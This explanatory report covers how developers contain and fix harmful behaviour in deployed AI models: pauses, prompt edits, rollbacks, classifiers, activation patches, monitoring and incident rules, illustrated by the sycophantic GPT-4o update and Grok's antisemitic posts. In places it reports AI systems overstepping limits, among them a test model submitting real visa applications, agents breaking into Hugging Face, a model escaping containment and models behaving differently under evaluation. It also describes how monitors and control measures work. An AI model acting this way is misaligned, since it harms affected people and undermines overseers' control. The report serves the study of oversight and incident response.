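# Fixing harmful behaviour in deployed AI models within hours: runtime patches, rollback and classifier updates

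## What can be changed in a deployed model without retraining it

Companies offer large language models to the public through chat products, apps and programming interfaces (APIs). Before releasing a model, its developer trains it with a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model produces text with the qualities the developer wants. Developers also test models before release, but some faults become apparent only once many people use the model. For example, it may encourage a user's delusions or give instructions that its training should have led it to refuse.

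Retraining is the thorough remedy, but adjusting the weights again, testing the resulting model and releasing it usually takes too long to be the first response. In the meantime, the developer can stop or restrict the service, rewrite the instructions the model receives, restore an earlier version, tighten the filters around the model, or alter the numbers it computes internally as it runs. The last method is newer than the others and comes from research into how models work. Whether it is fast and safe enough to add anything to them is an open question.

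Engineers call the running of a trained model inference. An inference-time intervention is a change to how a model behaves while it runs that leaves its weights alone. A runtime patch is an inference-time intervention that a developer ships to correct one identified fault in a deployed model. Retraining yields a different model, whereas a patch keeps the old one in place, fault included, and works on what goes into it, what comes out, or what happens in between. Take the patch away and the fault returns. (Pausing the service or restoring an earlier model is strictly speaking neither, since the faulty model then does not run at all.)

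### The path of one request

Suppose a health insurer runs a chat assistant on a model it rents from a developer through an API. A user writes that they feel fine, have decided to stop taking their blood-pressure tablets, and want the assistant to cancel the repeat prescription. The model is sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with users and praise them when it should object.

Software puts the system prompt, the text that instructs the model in every conversation, before this message. The insurer has written one that describes the assistant's job and its limits, and the model's developer may have added another. Either company can rewrite its own part within hours, because the prompt is ordinary text and new conversations start with the new version. Either could, for example, add a sentence telling the model never to endorse stopping a prescribed medicine. The model might not comply, because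 the prompt is only one input alongside everything the user writes.

Many systems then pass the request through an input classifier. A classifier flags or blocks requests or answers, and it can be a separate model, usually much smaller than the main one. Typically it computes a score for some category of harm, and the surrounding software blocks the request or sends it elsewhere if the score exceeds a threshold. A developer can move the threshold, add a rule or train the classifier on new examples without changing the main model. The message about the tablets is hard for an input classifier to catch, though, because the harm is in the answer and not the request.

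The model converts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands long. These lists, called activations, pass through a series of layers, and each layer uses its weights to compute an adjustment to them. The weights are the same for every user, but the activations are specific to each request. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

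A developer can read a model's activations with a probe or change them with a steering vector. A probe is a small classifier that, in its simplest form, computes *w · h + b*, where *h* is the list of activations at some layer, *w* is a list of learned weights of the same length and *b* is a constant. A high total means that the property in question, such as flattery, is probably present. A steering vector is a direction that the software adds to the activations or removes from them to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Conditional steering does this only when the input or the activations meet some test, so the patch would act on the conversation about tablets and leave one about billing alone. Probes and steering vectors are both part of the software that runs the model, and they leave the weights file unchanged. The insurer can normally use neither, because the API only accepts and returns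 text and gives no access to the layers.

The answer then passes through an output classifier, which scores the text either once it is finished or as it is generated. In the insurer's case, this is the first filter that receives the harmful sentence. The developer can adjust the same settings as on the input classifier, and they are just as hard to get right. A threshold low enough to catch all bad medical encouragement will also block some harmless answers about tablets.

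To cancel the prescription, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and conventional software carries it out using credentials that the insurer has granted. Control is firmest at this point, because the model cannot cancel anything once the insurer withdraws those credentials. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the ways in which AI agents are open to attack, lists the emergency steps for an agent under suspicion: revoke its credentials, block its outgoing network traffic, freeze its queues of pending work and take a snapshot of the isolated environment it runs in. These steps are easier if they have been prepared in advance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, advises organisations to give an agent only the access its task requires, restrict its network connections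 to an approved list where possible, and build mechanisms that can quickly block, contain or terminate it. It also tells organisations to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, so a restriction that is written down but not enforced offers little protection. Revoking the credentials does not change the model's answer, so the user still reads that giving up the tablets is a good idea.

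### Why a behavioural fault is not an ordinary bug

An engineer who learns that the insurer's website charges some customers twice can usually reproduce the error, find the line of code that causes it, correct the line and run the same case again. Little of this works for the flattering assistant, because sycophancy is a tendency spread through the model's weights, with no single line to correct. The same weights also produce the assistant's politeness, grammar and knowledge of blood pressure, so a change that weakens the flattery can weaken these too. Engineers call it a regression when something that worked before a fix works worse after it.

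Reproducing the fault is also harder. Because the model chooses each token partly by chance, the same message may get a sound warning many times and praise the next. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, notes that a model's behaviour can differ subtly or vastly under identical input. Testers therefore have to judge a fix by how often the fault still occurs. If it occurs in one answer in a thousand, a tester who samples a thousand answers has about a 37% chance of seeing no example, and needs around three thousand clean answers to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen below that level. Even then the test may mislead, because some models can detect that they are being evaluated and may act differently in real use.

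The developer also cannot simply look inside the model and find the cause. Rao and colleagues list the lack of direct visibility into a model's properties as one of the main gaps in monitoring. This gap affects companies unequally. The insurer knows its own software but cannot see inside the model, while the developer can inspect the model's activations but may not know what the insurer's software does with the answers.

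### The available fixes

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) separates the measures open to deployers, such as the insurer, from those open to the model's provider. Deployers can disable an application or contain its connections to other systems. Providers can revoke API access, restrict agents, return to an earlier version of the model that they know to be safe, or retrain. The table also covers prompts, classifiers and activations.

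| Fix | What it alters | Who can apply it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Access to the model, a feature or a tool; the model itself stays the same | The provider for all users; a deployer for its own product | Restore access |
| Prompt edit | The text in front of each conversation | Whoever writes that part of the system prompt | Put the old text back |
| Rollback | Which version of the model, or of the software around it, serves users | The provider; a deployer too, if the provider still offers the earlier version | Return to the newer version |
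| Classifier update | Which requests and answers get through | Whoever runs the classifier, provider or deployer | Restore the old classifier, rule or threshold |
| Activation patch | The model's internal computation as it runs | Only a party that runs the weights and controls the software around them | Switch the patch off; the weights have not changed |
| Retraining | The weights | A party with the weights and the means to train them | Go back to the saved old weights, losing the other changes made in the same training |

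The activation patch is unusual among the methods in this table because it acts inside the model, as retraining does, but can be removed as cleanly as a prompt edit. That combination is most of its appeal. However, few parties can apply it, so a deployer that finds a fault has to persuade its provider to act.

"Undo" in the last column applies to the system, not to its effects. For example, restoring last week's model does not reinstate a prescription that the assistant has already cancelled. Rao and colleagues report that one participant at the NIST workshops asked whether there was "some way to backtrack" once harm had arisen.

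Every row also assumes that somebody controls the machines on which the model runs. Nobody controls all of them for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and run them on hardware the developer cannot access. The developer cannot recall the weights or patch the copies centrally. It can correct its own hosted service, publish new weights and ask other hosts to switch, but a user who prefers the old behaviour can keep the old file. System prompts, classifiers and steering vectors are separate from the weights, so anyone who runs a copy can leave them out. Open weights can also help with a response, since a hospital that runs such a model on its own servers can apply an activation patch itself without waiting for the developer. A closed model is largely in the same position if someone steals its weights, and NIST, NSA and CISA say that the channels through which weights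 could be copied deserve particular attention.

### Detect, contain, repair, recover

AI developers borrow much of the vocabulary of security teams, who have long worked under this sort of pressure. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the standard US guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a life cycle in which governing, identifying risks and protecting systems are preparation, and the response itself consists of Detect, Respond and Recover. Respond includes containment, which stops an incident from spreading, and eradication, which removes what the attacker used or left behind, for example by deleting malware or closing breached accounts. A model with a bad tendency contains no intruder to eradicate, so "repair" is a better word here than "eradication".

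For the insurer, detection might begin with a complaint, or with a monitor that flags an unusual number of answers about stopping medication. Removing the assistant's ability to cancel prescriptions contains part of the harm, and a stricter output classifier contains more. Repair means making the model itself answer properly, and a prompt edit or an activation patch may do this until retraining is done. Recovery means returning to normal service and checking that it is normal. These stages can overlap. For example, rolling back to an earlier model that doesn't have the fault can contain the harm and repair the fault in one step.

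The NIST guide by Nelson and colleagues similarly tells responders to verify backups before restoring from them. Its advice to decide how long a containment measure may stay in place also applies well to models. It distinguishes an emergency workaround, which responders must remove within hours, from a temporary one with a two-week limit and from a permanent solution. The guide also warns that wanting to return to normal quickly can conflict with the need to investigate. This conflict is sharp with models, because a hurried change to the prompt or version can destroy the conditions that produced the fault. *SoK* recommends preserving logs, conversation histories and snapshots of the agent's memory, then turning the incident into regression tests so that later versions are tested on the same case.

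The guide's scope fits AI faults less well. It covers only cybersecurity incidents, which it defines as threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or breaches of law or security policy. An assistant that congratulates a patient on abandoning treatment can do harm without leaking information or becoming unavailable. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, made the same point about scope at a workshop that NIST held in May 2026 to look for gaps in existing guidance. At the same workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction, and classed sycophancy as a malfunction. NIST planned to update its existing guidance to cover attacks and to write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

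Many AI incidents are malfunctions rather than attacks. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95% of which involved no attacker. Those incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before chatbots came into wide use, and the share may well be different now, but guidance written around an adversary would have missed nearly all of them. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, argues that frameworks such as NIST's do not adequately cover decisions whose reasons nobody can observe, or abnormal behaviour that nobody can control. According to Rao and colleagues, participants in the earlier NIST workshops complained that it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly.

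The October 2026 key practices fill part of the gap. They treat the AI system as the source of an incident rather than its target, and they cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. (NIST now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it wrote "AI" in the spring.) But NIST, NSA and CISA wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and define incidents as significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies or controls. That definition clearly covers an agent that breaks out of its test environment, but probably not a flattering answer to a patient.

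NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the November announcement of its report on the May meeting, still lists several tasks as future work: updating the cybersecurity guide, creating new resources to help model developers prepare, collecting better evidence, and dividing responsibility more clearly between developers, deployers and users. Rules requiring companies to report incidents will not accomplish these tasks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an industry body, warns against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond. Brennen, whose advice is the most concrete, recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, because it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. The plan should describe what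 to do with the system while the cause is still unknown.

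## How long a response takes and where the hours go

A response has five phases: detection, decision, building the fix, testing it and releasing it to all users. Detection lasts from the first harmful answer until someone at the company recognises a fault. Decision lasts from then until someone with the authority to act orders a response. The phases can overlap, since a team can draft a new system prompt while managers decide whether to use it, but users remain exposed until a fix reaches them.

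A faster way to make an activation patch shortens the time needed to build a fix and perhaps to release it. It doesn't speed up detecting the problem or deciding how to respond, and it could lengthen testing, because engineers have less experience with how activation patches fail than with how prompt changes or rollbacks fail.

### Noticing the fault

Ordinary software failures tend to be easy to notice because failed requests show up on a dashboard. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change that the company reversed within the hour. A flattering answer is harder to notice because it counts as a successful request, and the user may be delighted with it.

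Reading conversations at random is a slow way to find such a fault. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and reviewers read 1,000 a day, they have about a 10% chance each day of seeing an example, and they might well take it for a fluke. Companies therefore rely on several channels. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public account of how it meets Californian and European rules, lists automated monitoring, reports from employees, feedback from users, notices from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform.

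An automated monitor can cover every conversation, but it also raises false alarms. Suppose a product handles 10 million conversations an hour, and a fault makes 1,000 of them harmful. A monitor that catches all 1,000 and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 will produce about 10,000 false alarms an hour, so ten flags in eleven are wrong. Staff who open a few flags may conclude that the monitor is misfiring. The hourly total of flags is a better signal because it rises by about a tenth when the fault appears, though this only works if normal traffic is fairly steady.

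Slow detection can also let a fault recur. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's testing of a model. The model was meant to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. Anthropic disclosed this in October. The department processed none of the applications, but nothing done after the first submissions prevented the later ones.

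Even fast detection may come after the damage is done. OpenAI monitors agents that other companies run through its API, and it warns those companies that the monitoring is asynchronous, meaning the agent keeps working while the monitor runs. An action may be complete before the monitor identifies a problem, and stopping the conversation does not undo the action. When a conversation is stopped, OpenAI advises the company to halt further actions in it, keep the records, and have the responsible person review any changes the agent has made. The API has no general way to resume the conversation, so a false alarm also disrupts the company's work.

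### Deciding to act

After a problem is flagged, staff must decide whether it is real, how serious it is and whether the harm justifies disrupting the service. They can argue about this for a long time if nobody has agreed in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a response rule that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. Probes, which OpenAI calls activation classifiers, first check the model's activations at every token it generates. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing the activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety,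 security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive.

The important part of the rule is its default, which is to stop the activity if staff are unsure. Staff will often still be unsure half an hour into an incident. The activity can still run for an hour if the alert takes its full 30 minutes and the check that follows takes another 30. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

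A decision to stop must then take effect. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a news report drawing on OpenAI's own account, describes one case in which about two and a half hours passed between an alert and a manual stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that now halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Both figures are for research systems, not public products. The 35 seconds are counted from the decision, so the system does not shorten detection or the debate over whether to stop.

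The 30-minute rule has a similarly limited scope. When OpenAI announced it, the required monitoring covered training and evaluation runs in which models at or above the level of its Sol model use tools, and all tool use by Astra, a stronger, then-unreleased model. The rule would be hard to apply unchanged to a public assistant. Pausing a research run mainly delays researchers, but pausing an assistant takes it away from everyone who relies on it. And a product whose monitor raises thousands of false alarms an hour would stay paused if every uncleared flag paused it.

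A company could instead tie its default to the severity of a fault and the number of confirmed cases. In their key practices for agents, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend setting clear indicators and a severity score in advance, writing a policy that matches defined scenarios with responses, building systems to enforce it automatically, and running drills. They also recommend giving affected outsiders a way to report incidents. The insurer could adopt most of this. Its policy might require the engineer on duty to remove the assistant's ability to cancel prescriptions, without waiting for a manager's approval, after three confirmed cases of the assistant encouraging someone to stop a medicine.

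It is less clear who may order a fix at a large developer. Under the incident response plan that OpenAI summarises in its framework, staff first assess whether an event qualifies as an AI safety incident, determine its severity and notify the appropriate internal teams. "Response teams" then investigate the cause, scope and impact, and contain or mitigate the incident if necessary. Longer-term solutions follow once the investigation is complete. These teams therefore appear to have the authority to contain an incident, but the framework does not name a person or role who can order a rollback or approve a patch, or who decides when the teams disagree. The internal plan may well do so. The framework does list the officers who may propose changes to it, including the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel.

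Deciding in advance who can approve a fix matters more for some fixes than for others. Taking one tool away from an agent is a small, reversible step, so a company can safely leave it to an engineer on duty. A rollback affects every user and may remove features that customers have paid for, so senior staff will probably want to be involved in the decision. The people who best understand an activation patch may be researchers who are not on call at night. A company that has not decided beforehand who can approve one may spend longer finding that person than building the patch.

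### Building, testing and releasing the fix

There are few public figures for how long it takes to build and test a fix, and OpenAI's framework sets no time limit for either. The time clearly depends on the method. Someone can write a new sentence for the system prompt or change a classifier's threshold in minutes. A steering vector takes longer because engineers need examples of the bad behaviour and of the behaviour they want, then must compute a direction and choose where and how strongly to apply it. Preparing examples and software before an incident can save much of this time.

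Testing is harder to shorten. To check a patch for a fault that occurs once in 10,000 answers, a tester needs about 30,000 clean answers. Enough machines can generate these in minutes, but people would need 1,000 hours to read them at two minutes each. In practice, testers use automated graders or a smaller set of messages that tend to trigger the fault. Someone still has to choose those messages and check that the grader is reliable, and both tasks take just as long when the patch was quick to make.

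Releasing a change takes time partly because the company has to copy it to many machines, and partly because it is sensible to release it in stages. The company first applies the change to a small share of traffic and expands the release only if measurements stay good. If a model handles 10 million conversations an hour and one in 10,000 is harmful, a 1% share contains about ten harmful conversations an hour without the patch, and about one if the patch prevents 90% of them. An hour may be enough to tell whether the patch works if the monitor finds every case. If it finds only one in ten, the company needs ten hours to collect the same evidence, or must expose ten times as many users to an unproven patch. Poor monitoring can therefore delay both finding the fault and testing the patch.

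### Deadlines for reporting

Legal deadlines do little to shorten these phases, because they mostly govern when a company must tell the authorities. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most capable models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred.

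The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It sets the deadline for a first report according to the harm:

| Harm in which the model is involved | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
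| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The time limit starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the company must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

A developer could meet all of these deadlines while the faulty model went on serving users. Duties to repair exist but are vaguer. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to mitigate serious risks, and the European Commission can request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, but the Act sets no deadline in hours for fixing a behavioural fault. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they respond to critical safety incidents. That could amount to a duty to repair, depending on what the company has promised. OpenAI uses its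 *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose. It promises to investigate incidents, contain them "if necessary" and address root causes, but sets no deadline for any of these steps.

The White House has come closer to demanding a fast response. According to Hoefer, its new task force on advanced AI told developers in October 2026 to report incidents without delay and to repair any harm "quickly", a term that remains undefined. The task force then appointed an official to design a process for reporting incidents to the federal government.

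Many faults will not trigger a report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from a research institute, notes that California officials did not consider the state's reporting threshold met even when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An assistant that praises a patient for giving up blood-pressure tablets would be even less likely to meet that threshold, although the incident might qualify in Europe if the patient came to serious harm. GovAI recommends widening the rules to cover near misses and incidents during training and internal use. It also recommends requiring developers to make plans to fix failures, and checking that they carry them out. This would connect reporting to repair, but over a longer period than the first day of a response.

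Voluntary disclosure can be even slower. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026, along with six reports on behaviour it had observed over the previous six months. Such reports can teach other developers something, but they come too late to help anyone who was using the model at the time.

### A 24-hour example

To compare the fixes, suppose a public assistant handles 10 million conversations an hour, and a new version gives a harmful answer in one of every 10,000, or 1,000 an hour. The company recognises the fault at hour zero and completes a rollback at hour 24, about as long as OpenAI took to withdraw a sycophantic version of its GPT-4o model in 2025. The old version does not have the fault and, for simplicity, the rollback has no effect until it is complete.

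In the meantime the company can edit the system prompt, which takes effect at hour 3 and removes 60% of the harmful conversations. It can also apply an activation patch, which takes effect at hour 8 and removes 90%. If it uses both, the total reduction is 90% from hour 8. The number of harmful conversations in each period is the period's length multiplied by the hourly rate during it, and the total is the sum over all periods.

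| Response | Calculation | Harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback alone | 24 × 1,000 | 24,000 |
| Rollback and prompt edit | 3 × 1,000 + 21 × 400 | 11,400 |
| Rollback and activation patch | 8 × 1,000 + 16 × 100 | 9,600 |
| Rollback, prompt edit and activation patch | 3 × 1,000 + 5 × 400 + 16 × 100 | 6,600 |

Although the patch arrives five hours later than the prompt edit, it does better here because it removes more of the harm. If it arrived at hour 10, the two would do equally well, and if it arrived any later, the prompt edit alone would be the better choice. But the company has no reason to choose only one. With the prompt edit already in place, the patch prevents a further 4,800 harmful conversations, compared with 14,400 when it is added to the rollback alone.

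The activation patch's value also depends on how long the rollback takes. If the company could complete the rollback in 12 hours, the prompt edit alone would leave 6,600 harmful conversations, and adding the patch would reduce this to 5,400, only 1,200 fewer. If the rollback took less than eight hours, the patch would arrive too late to help. Activation patches are therefore most useful when a company cannot return to an earlier version quickly, or when the earlier version has the same fault.

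Suppose the patch's eight hours consist of one for the decision, two for building, three for testing and two for release. If the patch could be built instantly, it would take effect at hour 6 and, with the prompt edit already in place, prevent another 600 harmful conversations. Recognising the fault two hours earlier would prevent 2,000, because nothing reduces the harm before the fault is recognised at hour zero. If the fault had been live for two days by then, it would already have caused 48,000 harmful conversations, twice as many as would follow if the company relied on the rollback alone.

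The example leaves out harm done by the fixes, and even a small amount would change the result. A patch that spoiled three in every 100,000 conversations during its 16 hours would cancel out the 4,800 conversations it saves beyond those saved by the prompt edit.

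## Pausing the service, editing the system prompt and rolling back

A company whose model misbehaves will usually pause the service, roll the model back to an earlier version or edit the system prompt. A pause is the most severe, because users lose the service altogether, and a prompt edit is the mildest. A pause or a prompt edit can take effect within minutes of a decision, whereas a rollback may take a day.

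A pause is the safest choice when the harm is serious or irreversible and nobody knows the cause, since it works whatever the cause is. A rollback makes sense when a recent version introduced the fault and the company trusts the version before it. Prompt edits suit milder faults and faults that came from the prompt itself. They can also reduce the harm while a company prepares a rollback, as OpenAI's edits did in April 2025.

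### Pausing a model or a feature

If the insurer switches off its assistant, it will stop giving patients bad advice, but it will also stop answering ordinary questions. Companies therefore try to pause as little as they can, perhaps only one tool, one feature or access for one group of users. Their options depend on the controls they built before the incident.

Anthropic lacked one such control in June 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and three days later the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the order took effect at once and that Anthropic had no reliable way to check who its users were. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to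 Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, once the government had lifted it. Anthropic was obeying a legal order rather than responding to a fault it had found, but a company that wanted to keep a faulty model away from children would have the same problem if it couldn't tell which users were children.

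A pause can also be too narrow. In January 2026 xAI's chatbot, Grok, was producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. Researchers had counted thousands of these images an hour (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). On 9 January, after weeks of abuse, xAI limited image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that anyone could still generate pictures for free in the separate Grok app, and the limit did not stop subscribers.

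On 14 January X announced a broader restriction. DW reports that the company had blocked everyone, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing. X also said that only subscribers could now create or edit images. The next afternoon The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter an image by clicking on it and choosing an edit button. xAI had taken five days to move from a partial restriction to a general one, and had still missed a route. A company that switches off a feature needs to list every way users can reach it and test each one afterwards.

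### How OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users that spring, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. This was a safety problem as well as an annoyance, because many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

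OpenAI's staff monitored early use and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that on Tuesday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said free users had the old version back and paying subscribers were still waiting. Most users therefore had the flattering version for about four days after the release was complete, the first two without any correction.

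The prompt edit seems to have removed one cause of the flattery, as well as telling the model to behave better. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows changes in system prompts, published the text from before and after the edit, which a well-known jailbreaker had extracted from ChatGPT. The old text included an instruction to "adapt to the user's tone and preference". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had launched the update with a system message that had unintended effects and had now "found an antidote". OpenAI says it made the change to mitigate much of the harm quickly, but gives no figure for its effect.

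OpenAI traces the main cause to training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the developer's systems rate them using several reward signals, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI also made other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. It believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

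The tests before release missed this mainly because none of them measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general chat, and the new model did well on them. Safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no score to support their impression. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

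That A/B test could hardly have caught the fault, because it relied on thumbs-up ratings and user preferences. Much the same kind of evidence had pushed the model towards flattery during training, so a more flattering model would tend to score better. Running the test for longer or on more users would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before release and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

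### Why a model takes longer to replace than code

OpenAI undid a different mistake much faster on 9 July 2025. At 2:10 pm Pacific time it deployed a faulty code change to a group of machines that assign work to other machines. The group mainly handled low-priority work, but some live models also depended on it. OpenAI says that, as a result, requests to its gpt-4.1-mini model failed more often for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search feature had many more errors for about 35 minutes. By 3:05 pm OpenAI had reversed the change.

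Rolling back code is quick partly because the old program is usually small and ready to run, whereas the weights of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes or more. Before a server can switch models, it has to finish or hand over the conversations it is handling, load the old weights into the memory of its AI chips and pass a check. Most companies don't have enough spare chips to run two full sets of servers at once, so they switch a few servers at a time. If a company switches 5% of its servers in each batch, and a batch takes an hour, the rollback takes 20 hours. Batches of 10% would halve the time but take twice as many servers out of service at once, which might overload the rest at busy times.

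OpenAI gives a similar reason for the 24 hours it needed in April. It wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new issues. Checking the fix also takes longer, because no error rate measures whether a model has stopped flattering people.

A company can roll back faster if it keeps the old version loaded on some of its machines for the first few days after a release. This is expensive, because those machines could be serving customers with the new version. Doing this would have helped with the GPT-4o update, whose fault became clear within three days. Releasing the update more slowly would also have helped, because a company that has moved only a tenth of its traffic to a new version has only that tenth to move back.

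### Grok's disused instructions

A company can replace a system prompt far faster than a model. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, said this to Fortune (2025) about Grok, just after xAI had rewritten its prompt. By then, a separate change to Grok's instructions was causing one of the best-known failures of a public chatbot.

Grok posts public replies on X to users who tag it. xAI (2025) says that at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025 it changed code that prepares the reply bot's input, and the change unexpectedly added a set of disused instructions. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". Grok then praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's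 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that it sometimes did so without a user prompting it.

xAI's staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate, but they left the bot running. They disabled its replies at 3:13 pm, when the change had been live for about 16 hours. At least three of those hours came after they had noticed the fault. A rule to pause first and investigate afterwards would have saved that time, and the pause was a fairly cheap one. As Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reports, users could still talk to Grok in private.

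To find the cause, xAI's engineers removed parts of the instructions and compared the results (a method called ablation). They traced the fault to three lines, including the one about tone. (OpenAI had removed a similar instruction from ChatGPT's prompt ten weeks earlier.) xAI deleted the whole set, simulated the threads that had produced the worst replies to check that the fault had gone, and restored the account on Saturday 12 July. The pause lasted more than three days, although deleting the text can't have taken more than a few minutes.

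### Was the prompt really to blame?

xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. There is some support for this. The company reported no effect on its other services, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, likewise found reports of trouble only with the public bot. If the private chat ran the same model, a fault that lay entirely in the weights should probably have appeared there too.

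Other evidence fits xAI's account less well. The company mainly emphasised that Grok was echoing extremist posts from users. TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) reports that the historian Angus Johnston called this "easily falsified". In one of the most widely shared examples, Grok made the first bigoted remark in the thread and continued while several users objected. The instruction to match the tone of other posts does not explain that case, though the line about not being afraid to offend might.

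Several critics thought that training must have played a part. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, said that a change in training was a more likely explanation than a system prompt. Mowshowitz was very confident that the suspected line in Grok's public prompt, about not shying away from politically incorrect claims, would not have caused anything similar in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Both commented before xAI published its explanation, which concerned different, disused instructions, so their comments don't refute it. But their broader point still holds, because neither set of instructions asked for praise of Hitler, and a well-trained model should not have produced it.

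Maginative (2025) quotes a post of 12 July in which Musk said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem using the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The most likely explanation is that the instructions triggered the behaviour and Grok's training had left it vulnerable to them. If so, xAI ended the incident by deleting the instructions but left the weakness in place.

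The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test in which reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts xAI had used on different dates. By 11 July, xAI's updates had pushed the answers to the right on more than half the questions, though Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A few sentences in a system prompt can therefore change many of a model's answers, but some tendencies can persist despite them.

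The incident also affected a new model, which no edit to the old prompt could have prevented. When users asked Grok 4, released that same week, for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison (2026) records that xAI responded with another prompt edit, instructing the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI later had to add the words "even when asked".

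### Prompt edits as a cause of incidents

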